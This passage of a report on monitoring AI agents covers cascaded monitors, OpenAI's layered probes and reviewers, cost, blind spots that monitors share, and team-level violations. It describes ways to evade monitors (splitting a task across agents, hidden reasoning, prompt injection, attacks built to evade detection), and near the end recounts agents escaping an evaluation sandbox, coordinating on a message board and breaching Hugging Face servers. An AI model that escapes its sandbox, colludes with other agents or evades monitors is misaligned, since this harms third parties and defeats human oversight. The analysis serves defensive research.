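The test is stronger evidence against this particular cheap stage than against cascades in general. A cheap monitor can't add false alarms of its own if it can only clear a step or escalate it. A language model may already be cheap enough to read everything. When Felicia and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4, the cost rose fifty-fold, the false positive rate stayed at 5.6% and recall fell slightly, to 93%. A company could run the small model on every step and keep expensive investigation for the steps it flags.

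### Escalating by complexity

The quality of the bottom tier also mattered in a medical system that uses language models at every level. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled the system on how nurses refer patients to doctors, and doctors to specialists. One agent chooses the kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the experts to three tiers. Each expert returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

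A case moves up if any expert in a tier recommends escalating it or if the tier agrees to escalate it after discussion. The tier above can refuse the case and send it back with comments. Another agent then reads all the opinions and gives the final assessment. Simple cases stay in the lowest tier, so the closest scrutiny goes to cases that are complex or possibly unsafe.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored highest on all five medical safety tests that Kim and colleagues used. Some of the leads were small. On one test it scored 92.0 against 91.3, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. It led on four of the five tests when compared with each rival's best result from any of three models. The adaptive tiers did more than 3.2% better than a fixed single tier.

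When Kim and colleagues removed one tier at a time, removing the bottom tier hurt results the most. Placing more advanced models in the lower tiers improved results by over 2% compared with less suitable arrangements. This agrees with the ceiling calculation but weakens the economic argument, because a good model costs the most in the tier that processes every case.

The system's agents also often asked for human help even when they were confident. When they asked with confidence above 0.90, it was mostly about cases they had rated as high or critical risk. They were escalating because of the stakes as well as their doubts, much as the rule above recommends. In a supplementary study, feedback from clinicians raised accuracy from 40% to 60% on deciding how urgently patients needed care.

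Kim and colleagues tested answers to medical questions, where cases aren't disguised to stay in the bottom tier, so their results provide little evidence about catching an agent that hides what it is doing. Letting a higher tier refuse a case would also be risky in a security monitor, because it adds another chance to dismiss real misbehaviour.

### The monitor OpenAI built

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI replaced its selective monitoring with a cascade. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers, called activation probes, that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. The probes pass possible problems to a series of more expensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.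 The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

Probes suit the first stage of a cascade because they need only a small calculation on numbers the model has already computed, whereas a text monitor has to run a second model over the agent's words. Probes require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its agents' model from a laboratory usually can't build them.

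OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than training it. The August post gives only this total, with a warning that it varies substantially between workloads. Without α or the compute used by each stage, an outsider can't tell whether most of the compute goes to probes, investigators, or investigating harmless work.

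OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a fuller account. It describes four automated layers below the human responders, and two press reports add detail.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Screen the model's internal activity, with a bias towards flagging too much |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
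| 2: investigative agent | Reads the agent's whole history and runs code in isolation to check the evidence |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that layer 1 also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The random sample can reveal gaps in what the probes detect, as random checks of low-tier agents can. Suppose the probes are blind to some behaviour that occurs fifty times, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the instances it reads. The reviewer then has about a 90% chance of finding at least one, and OpenAI can retrain the probes if it does. The sample adds almost nothing to recall,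 however. If the probes catch 90% of misbehaviour, reviewing 5% of the rest raises the total to 90.5%.

Some traffic skips the probes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex straight to layer 1. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. The probes can't limit recall on this traffic, but the reviewer has to read all of it.

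OpenAI therefore still uses criticality to decide which work skips the probes and which models the system covers, even though it has committed itself to broad, lightweight monitoring. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only most workloads for the wider group of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

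OpenAI tests the system itself, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and deliberate attempts to defeat it. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of OpenAI's Hugging Face replay has appeared, so the system is better evidence that a laboratory can afford this kind of monitoring than of how much the monitoring catches.

### How the view drives the cost

The cost of a text monitor depends heavily on how much of the record it reads at each check. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express the cost of monitoring one run as

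input price × text read over all checks + output price × samples per check × text written over all checks.

"Samples" here means repeated verdicts on the same step, which the monitor averages. In most of their experiments, each check used five.

If a monitor reads only the newest message, it reads each message at most once, and the amount of text it reads grows in proportion to the length of the run. If it rereads the whole history at every message, it reads n(n + 1)/2 messages' worth of text over a run of n equally long messages. Doubling the length of the run therefore doubles the amount of text read under the first method and roughly quadruples it under the second.

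Pramod and colleagues point out that the gap is smaller in practice, because messages differ in length and a monitor doesn't have to run after every one. Running it only when the agent speaks or acts, and not after each user message and tool result, avoids much of the rereading. If the monitor reads only a fixed number of recent steps, the total amount it reads grows linearly again. In *StepShield*, a judge shown the five preceding steps caught slightly more than one shown the whole history, 62% against 60%, and reacted sooner. However, a fixed window will miss a plan that unfolds over more steps than the window covers.

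Longer reasoning by the monitor was usually a poor use of money. Pramod and colleagues asked two models to think step by step before scoring, using four families of instructions. On Gemma 4, where they had recorded the output, this made it 49 to 80 times longer and improved detection a little. On Qwen3.6, it made the output 38 to 113 times longer and detection slightly worse in every family.

Their benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated runs and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants an instruction in material the agent reads, like the customer email in the running example. The table shows the recall of four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, with false positives held to at most 10%. Each monitor in the table rated the agent's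 latest action, using either the newest message alone or the whole history as context.

| Model size | Decomposition, newest message | Decomposition, whole history | Injection, newest message | Injection, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 69.1% | 77.9% | 59.1% | 46.3% |
| 4 billion | 73.0% | 89.5% | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| 9 billion | 69.7% | 92.6% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| 27 billion | 83.6% | 94.9% | 75.1% | 99.8% |

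Seeing the whole record helped in every case except one. The smallest model got worse at spotting injections, perhaps because it couldn't pick out the relevant part. The 9-billion-parameter model would make a reasonable first stage for a cascade. It would escalate about one harmless run in ten and limit the cascade's detection rate to roughly 88% to 93%. With the 2-billion-parameter model as the first stage, the cascade would catch fewer than 60% of injections, however good the later stages were.

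The same monitors would be poor at making the final decision. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the permitted false positive rate from 10% to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack on Gemma 4 had no threshold that met the limit. At a typical company, where nearly all work is harmless, even a 2% rate would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. A cheap monitor can provide the recall, but a more discriminating stage needs to check what it flags.

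The monitor's task matters as much as its size. When the same Gemma model rated the malice of the whole conversation instead of the agent's latest action, it could hardly distinguish successful injections from failed ones, because the planted instruction appears in both. It gave at least one message the maximum score in 63% of the harmless runs. As the first stage of a cascade on such traffic, it would call the strong monitor at least once in each of those runs, however high the company set the threshold.

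Refusals cause a milder form of this problem. Pramod and colleagues stopped harmful runs at the first harmful step and had the agent refuse there. With most models, monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs because the agent's preparatory steps had already looked suspicious. A large number of attacks could therefore sharply raise the cost of monitoring even if the agents refuse them all.

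The monitors also often raised flags at the wrong time. In decomposition attacks, monitors that rated actions placed their first flag between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only a third to a half of runs. Nearly all the rest of their flags came too early. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. An early flag is useful to a cascade only if the system keeps watching. If the strong monitor reviews the draft, finds nothing conclusive and ends its review, the agent can later send the email with too little scrutiny.

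All of these results come from artificial records. A single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and invented every tool result, and models also labelled where the harm began in the decomposition runs. Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores are not evidence of robustness against someone deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

### Hidden reasoning and shared blind spots

The upper layers of OpenAI's system read the agent's written reasoning, so they would have less evidence if models stopped reasoning in plain words. Training can cause this. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intent. OpenAI's October account has a section on avoiding that incentive. Probes give some protection because they don't depend on how the reasoning is worded, but nobody has yet shown that they detect kinds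 of misbehaviour their developers didn't anticipate.

A monitor that also reads the agent's tool calls and their results has other evidence to use. Pramod and colleagues tested one that rates the malice of the whole conversation. It flagged 70% of 50 harmful runs with nothing hidden, 72% with the user's stated intentions hidden, and 84% with the agent's commentary hidden too. They kept the threshold they had set on unmasked harmless runs, so some of the increase may only mean that the monitor gives sparse records higher scores. Still, it flagged most of these runs without the agent's explanations. Actions that look innocent without the reasoning behind them would be a harder test.

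Shared blind spots are a more serious objection to cascades, although they don't reduce recall. Suppose two stages each detect 90% of misbehaviour. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cascade catches 81%. If they miss exactly the same cases, it catches 90%, because the strong stage confirms everything the first correctly flagged. But stages that make the same mistakes also raise the same false alarms, so the strong stage stops filtering them out. Worse, the random sample loses its purpose, since a reviewer that shares the probes' blind spots will also pass the cases they missed.

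Running the same monitor again doesn't solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite *SLEIGHT-Bench*, a collection of 40 attacks built to evade monitors. With false positives held to 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the attacks in all ten attempts at each. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, the monitor would miss it all ten times only about once in 1,000.

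Running different monitors side by side works better. If two cheap monitors each catch 90% of misbehaviour and the system escalates whatever either one flags, it can catch at most 99% when their mistakes are unrelated and 90% when they are identical. Unrelated mistakes also raise α, because two monitors with false positive rates of 10% each would together escalate 19% of harmless actions. In an experiment that Pramod and colleagues also cite, Koran and colleagues found that three diverse monitors brought 2.4 times the improvement of three copies of one monitor.

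Using a variety of monitors has limited benefit if each one reads only one agent at a time. As Pramod and colleagues note, an orchestrator can divide a harmful goal among several sub-agents so that no sub-agent's record reveals it, and a cheap monitor then has nothing suspicious to escalate.

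## The case for monitoring the team as a whole

Suppose a company promises its staff that a survey is anonymous. One agent sorts the comments by office and job title so that managers can see where the problems are. Another updates the staff directory, which lists everyone's office and job title. Both agents do their jobs correctly and save the results in a shared folder. If the Leeds office has only one accountant, anyone who opens both files can tell what she wrote.

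A monitor has to look at both agents' records to see the problem here. However good it is, it would find nothing to flag in either record alone, because the sorted comments and the directory are harmful only in combination. There would be no problem if the directory left out job titles or if the comments were sorted by topic.

### Violations that belong to no single agent

A violation is team-level if the agents' trajectories together break a rule, but each trajectory could also occur in a team run that breaks none. A per-agent monitor sees only one agent's trajectory, so it gives the same result in both runs. If it flags the trajectory, it raises a false alarm in the run that breaks no rule. A per-agent monitor that never raises false alarms therefore misses every team-level violation.

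Accepting some false alarms helps only if the trajectory is more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones. If it is equally common in both, the monitor flags the same share of each, so its recall equals its false positive rate and it does no better than flagging trajectories at random.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that approving agents in advance runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a company wants a list of approved agents on which two agents both appear if and only if they are safe together. The agent that sorts comments by job title is safe alongside a directory agent that omits job titles, so it must go on the list. The agent that publishes job titles is safe alongside one that sorts comments by topic, so it must go on the list too. Both agents are then on the list, although together they expose the accountant. *Safety is Non-Compositional*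 (2026) shows that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither has alone, if it requires one ability from each.

Real models produce such violations without planning them. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in teams whose instructions and tools didn't mention the relevant rules. In cases where combining harmless data revealed something sensitive, the agents broke the rules 15% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Better instructions would probably lower those rates, but no single agent had enough information to spot the problem.

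In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models used as monitors have the predicted blind spot. They compared separate runs of one agent instead of members of a team, but the same logic applies. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but the reasons she is busy must not affect which free times it offers. In two runs with identical free slots, the assistant offers different times because one of the busy slots in one run is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own. Nine models almost always approved a violation of this type when they judged one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs.

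But seeing both isn't always enough. An assistant that picks free slots at random would also make different offers, so an overseer may need many runs to distinguish a leak from chance. Somebody also has to specify what information the assistant may use, which Pandey and colleagues say can take substantial human judgement.

Pramod and colleagues point out that in a team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator's own record contains every request it sends to a sub-agent, so a monitor can see how it divided the task without reading every agent's record. This is a strong reason to watch the orchestrator closely, but it doesn't help if the orchestrator runs on somebody else's computers. The two agents in the survey example may not have an orchestrator, and the same is true of unintended teams such as the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026.

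### Three tiers and a verdict of "unknown"

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for violations of this kind and tests it on a simulated military surveillance mission. Three drones and a ground vehicle watch two sectors, and a language model plans each vehicle's actions. The vehicles' orders forbid them to compile a full profile of a protected facility without approval. A planted note leads the planners to divide the profile among the vehicles, and each vehicle collects a part it is allowed to collect.

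The design has three tiers. On each vehicle, a platform monitor checks the rules for that vehicle, such as which sensors it may use and how much it may transmit. A squad monitor combines the reports of a few vehicles and checks, for example, whether too many of them are in one zone. The mission monitor covers the whole group. It raises an alarm if the vehicles have together collected all four parts of the profile without approval, or if one of them has entered a restricted zone without prior permission. It also enforces a limit on the group's radio transmissions, which the vehicles break if

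Σ eᵢ > B,

where eᵢ is the amount vehicle i transmits within a set period and B is the budget for the mission.

In one test, the vehicles had a total of 1,200 bytes to send, with a limit of 500 bytes per vehicle and a mission budget of 900. When two vehicles shared the job, each sent 600 bytes and broke its own limit. When four shared it, each sent only 300, so only the mission monitor could detect that the team had exceeded its budget.

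The mission monitor gives a finding of "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and grades the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The system numbers every report, so a gap in the numbers shows that one was lost. It also keeps its own clock, so it detects when a vehicle goes silent. If the evidence is not sound, "no violation" becomes "unknown". A finding of "violation" stands even if some reports are missing, because further reports can't bring a total back under its limit.

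That reasoning is weaker for rules with exceptions. If the system loses the message that gave a vehicle permission to enter a zone, a permitted entry could look like a violation. Kekatos and colleagues saw no false violations when they repeated a harmless mission with the same faults, but returning "unknown" whenever a permission might be missing would be safer.

The attack caused three violations: the forbidden profile, the excess transmissions and an unauthorised entry. The researchers ran it three times, once without faults, once with one lost report and once with one vehicle jammed. The last column of the table shows how many violations a monitor missed across all three runs while giving the mission a clean verdict.

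| Monitor | No fault | Lost report | Jammed vehicle | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitors only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Joint monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Joint monitor that tracks gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

All the detections come from reading the reports together. Tracking the gaps adds no detections, but it shows the commander that a question is still open. When three more types of violation were included, the numbers of false all-clears were 18, 9 and 0. The mission monitor also raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled the attacks, including one where the vehicles were approved to compile the full profile.

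Monitoring for silence involves a trade-off between false warnings and slow detection. When the system flagged any gap of two seconds without a message, ordinary communication delays caused about 2.9 false warnings per mission. Waiting ten seconds eliminated them, but the system then took about nine seconds to detect a jammed vehicle.

Kekatos and colleagues present these results as a check that the design works, not as an estimate of its accuracy in real use. Their task is much easier than monitoring an office team because they assume that the rules name the forbidden combinations in advance and that a misled planner can't falsify its vehicle's reports. A company can get trustworthy reports by recording tool calls automatically, but it is unlikely to have written a rule about survey comments and job titles before anyone noticed the problem.

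Violations that build up gradually may be harder to catch than those confined to one step, even for a monitor designed to track them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), such a monitor recognised 38 of 40 violations (95%) confined to one step of an agent's work and 69 of 80 (86%) that accumulated over several. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, human reviewers wrongly approved 7 of 30 cases, whether or not the system explained the consequences of the action to them.

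### Following a problem through the team

Explicit rules work well for totals and known combinations. Another approach is to record how agents influence one another and look for dangerous chains of influence. In the team that fixes the login bug, a monitor with this record could trace the release back to the hostile customer email.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, draw this map as a graph. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an edge, an arrow from one node to another. Before the team starts, the monitor reads the agents' roles and permissions to work out which connections are possible. A language model then suggests normal and dangerous routes for security experts to correct. During the run, the monitor adds each interaction to the graph and checks it at three levels:

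- At a node, it checks whether an agent or tool is behaving as its role requires.
- At an edge, it looks for planted instructions or an unauthorised change to the task.
- Along a path, it compares the sequence of interactions with a library of known attacks.

When a path looks suspicious, the monitor checks its nodes and edges again with a lower threshold for raising an alarm. If it still finds nothing wrong with them, it passes the path to a person. The graph also makes an alarm easier to investigate, because it shows where the problem entered and which agents passed it on.

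He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft, with two attack paths for each. They report that the monitor detected the attacks but give no recall or false positive rate, so the tests show only that the method can work.

The examples are also weak evidence for monitoring the team as a whole. One attack on the email assistant follows the same route as an ordinary automatic reply, from the inbox through the classifier and the responder to the outgoing mail. The monitor can't tell the two apart by their route, so it has to rely on the contents of the messages. In the published Magentic-One transcript, the agent that runs code warns that the script it received could be a security risk. A monitor that read only that agent's record could have noticed the warning.

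A graph of messages may also miss agents that never communicate. The two survey agents would be connected only through their shared folder, and nothing suspicious would pass between them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves that a graph made only of links between pairs can't represent a danger that requires two things at once. To catch such a danger, the monitor needs a rule about the combination, like the mission monitor's rule about the four parts of the profile.

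He and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends heavily on the quality of the policies, and that keeping the graph up to date could take a lot of resources for large teams. The monitor also relies on language models, so the attacks it looks for might mislead it too.

### Learning what normal teamwork looks like

A monitor trained on enough ordinary work may not need a list of known attacks. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network called an autoencoder on harmless runs of a team. The network compresses the record of a run and then reconstructs it. It becomes good at reconstructing runs like those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened.

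One version of the network uses measurements such as how long each agent ran, how much text it produced and how often it used tools. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of what the agents wrote. A combined version uses both. It reads the agents' work in sequence, so it can learn patterns across the whole team.

The researchers collected more than 2,000 harmless runs of each of seven applications and tested the monitor on sets of 200 runs, half of them faulty. The table shows results for the combined version on the five applications built with one of the two software platforms. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output separately. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

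| Failure | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of per-agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in web pages | 94% | 6% | 94% | 55% |
| Hostile instructions in the prompt | 84% | 24% | 80% | 71% |
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 77% | 57% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 66% | 91% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% | 48% | 80% |

The monitor did best on the web attack, which made the agents loop and so changed how long they ran. It did worse than guessing on poisoned memory, where the agents worked normally but with false information. The version that used only embeddings reached 72% on poisoned memory, so the performance measurements seem to have added noise. GPT-4o was much better on bias and poisoned memory even though it looked at one agent at a time, so monitoring the whole team doesn't make up for an inability to interpret the text.

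Across seven failure scenarios, counting three kinds of hostile prompt separately, the combined version averaged 75% accuracy, 77% recall and a 26.7% false positive rate. If ten of 10,000 runs were faulty, it would catch about eight of them and raise nearly 2,700 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that classifies each alarm and can dismiss it, which cuts the false positive rate by about 60% on average but would still leave more than 1,000 false alarms in this example.

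The monitor's main advantage is speed. It takes 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model judge, so it could be the first stage of a cascade. But the company has to train it on each application and retrain it after some changes, such as replacing a tool. Most of the tested failures also started in one place and spread, so the results are little evidence of how well it detects violations in which every agent behaves normally.

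### Linking work across accounts

A company that sells access to a model sees many agents without knowing which of them are on the same team. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code against thirty targets, with an outside orchestrator that divided the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic had to reconstruct the operation from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to make those connections while an attack was still in progress. In their test attacks, an orchestrator split a hacking exercise into ordinary-looking tasks and gave them to agents in separate accounts. In an initial comparison, a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all the attacks that stayed in one conversation.

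Their own monitor is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier activity. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each existing cluster of similar conversations. The conversation joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
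3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. The system escalates if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, or if the cluster has several moderately suspicious conversations whose highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
4. A language model reads the evidence from the different accounts and decides whether to refuse the request.

A request can reach the expensive language model because of what other accounts have done, which doesn't happen in an ordinary cascade. Comparing a request only with cluster averages takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, and the rest waited for the language model.

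In the main tests, the researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. That rate means about 400 wrongful refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. Attacks are probably a much smaller share of real traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large.

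The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, a measure of how many harmful steps came before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. The researchers counted a missed attack as lasting for the agent's whole run, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. Earlier detection still helps because a company can then refuse the attackers' remaining requests.

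Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related activity sometimes ended up in different clusters, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers changed the design. The exercise also showed that the monitor was useful against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reuse similar wording across accounts. A determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task, and Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

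### Why teamwork causes false alarms

The stateful monitor adds up suspicion scores that are too low to act on separately. Pooling weak evidence this way can be very effective. Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 missions in which the measurement of each vehicle's transmissions contained a random error. They scored how well a measurement separated missions that broke the limit from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single vehicle's measurement scored 0.50, while the group's total scored 0.96. However, the simulation used independent errors, and agents that work together don't behave independently.

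Suppose a monitor gives each of n agents a suspicion score, and harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1. In a coordinated violation, every score rises by 0.4 on average, which is too little to notice in any one agent. The total rises by 0.4n. If ρ is the correlation between the harmless scores of any two agents, the total has a standard deviation of √(n + n(n − 1)ρ), so

pooled signal = 0.4n ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

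For 100 agents whose scores vary independently, the total rises by 40 and its standard deviation is 10, so the signal is 4 standard deviations. If the correlation between agents' scores is only 0.05, the standard deviation grows to √595, or about 24.4, and the signal shrinks to about 1.6 standard deviations. The table shows the resulting recall if the scores are normally distributed and the overseer allows a 1% false positive rate.

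| What the monitor scores | Signal, in standard deviations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4 | 3% |
| 100 agents, independent | 4.0 | 95% |
| 100 agents, correlation 0.05 | 1.6 | 25% |

Making the team bigger hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.05 the signal cannot exceed 0.4 ÷ √0.05, or about 1.8, however many agents the monitor includes.

If an overseer wrongly assumes that the agents are independent, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless team runs would flag about 17% of them. Correlation between the agents causes nearly all of these false alarms. Of the total variance of 595, 100 comes from agents varying separately and 495 from their varying together.

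Ordinary teamwork is therefore likely to be the main source of false alarms for a monitor that pools scores. Agents on a team share a task, files and often a model, so their scores rise and fall together. While the company's three agents fix the login bug, their records fill up with passwords and security code, and all three may look more suspicious than usual at the same time.

To fix this, the monitor needs an outside comparison, such as other teams doing similar work or earlier runs of the same team. Subtracting the team's own average score doesn't work, because a violation that involves every agent raises the average too. LumiMAS gets its comparison from training on harmless runs, so it needs retraining when the work changes. The mission monitor avoids the problem by checking for specific combinations instead of adding up suspicion, but it can only check for combinations that somebody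 has thought of.

A language model that reads all the records might recognise that the login bug explains the passwords. But more context doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tested monitors on single agents, a language-model judge without context caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of harmless runs. A version that also saw recent steps caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of harmless runs. Both changes could be due to chance, and they don't suggest that the judge got better at telling violations from harmless runs. Whole histories usually helped the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, so the benefit seems to depend on the monitor and on what it has to judge.

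### Cost, privacy and other organisations' records

The most direct kind of joint monitoring would take an extremely large amount of compute. Suppose 100 agents each take 100 equally long steps. Per-agent monitors that reread an agent's history at each of its steps would read about 505,000 steps' worth of text in total. A joint monitor that reread the whole team's history whenever any agent took a step would read about 50 million.

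None of the systems with published timings works like that. The mission monitor reads short, structured reports and needs 1.2 milliseconds to check 1,000 vehicles. LumiMAS reduces each run to numbers, and the stateful monitor sends only a few conversations to its language model. These methods make joint monitoring practical by discarding information, but the discarded information may be what connects the agents. For example, a log that records only which files the survey agents saved wouldn't show that both had used job titles. A joint monitor also can't find collusion that the agents have successfully hidden from their transcripts, even if it reads them in full.

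Privacy is a harder objection, because a joint monitor brings together information that a company may have good reason to keep apart. To check whether the survey comments and the directory identify the accountant, the monitor has to read both, so it can create the exposure it is meant to detect. A company can reduce the risk by limiting who has access to the monitor and deleting records quickly. It can also keep most conversations out of the final stage, as the stateful monitor does by showing its language model only extracts from suspicious clusters. But the system still has to process every conversation to form the clusters, and a false alarm can expose several innocent customers' conversations to the model together.

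Sometimes nobody has all the records. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that a monitor that reads every agent's context would help, but that the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety systems. Problems also tend to arise where records are divided. In tests reported in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, violations were concentrated where data crossed from one organisational domain to another, because the agent using the data didn't know the rules of the domain it came from. The paper proposes a shared monitor with knowledge of every domain's rules. That is realistic for departments of one company but much less so for competitors.

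Organisations that won't share their records could still share conclusions drawn from them. In the surveillance simulation, each squad sends the mission monitor a partial result with a grade for the evidence behind it, and the monitor combines the results. Two companies could do the same, and a joint monitor could return "unknown" if one of them sent nothing. Sharing conclusions would be enough to enforce a joint spending limit, since each company would only have to report a total. It would be much less useful if one company held the survey comments and the other held the directory, because each would honestly report that it had found nothing wrong.

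## What monitoring covered and missed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, and it intended every agent to work alone and without internet access. Because OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from doing so.

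OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published detailed accounts of what the agents did. These accounts make the incident the best real test so far of the three monitoring approaches, although it is only one case.

### From a request for a file to an attack

The agents got out through a shared server that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could use the board without hacking anything. By 26 May, some agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly by using information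 from the board.

Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. The observation doesn't seem to have spread widely. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know the board existed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and brought a new copy online on 6 July. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations restarted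 on 7 July.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board. On 9 July, one of them broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. On 10 July, another found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the outside investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

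Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just over eight days after the first breach, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. After the alert, they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The companies recognised the connection only when they compared their findings.

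### Who took part, and why

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board.

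They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

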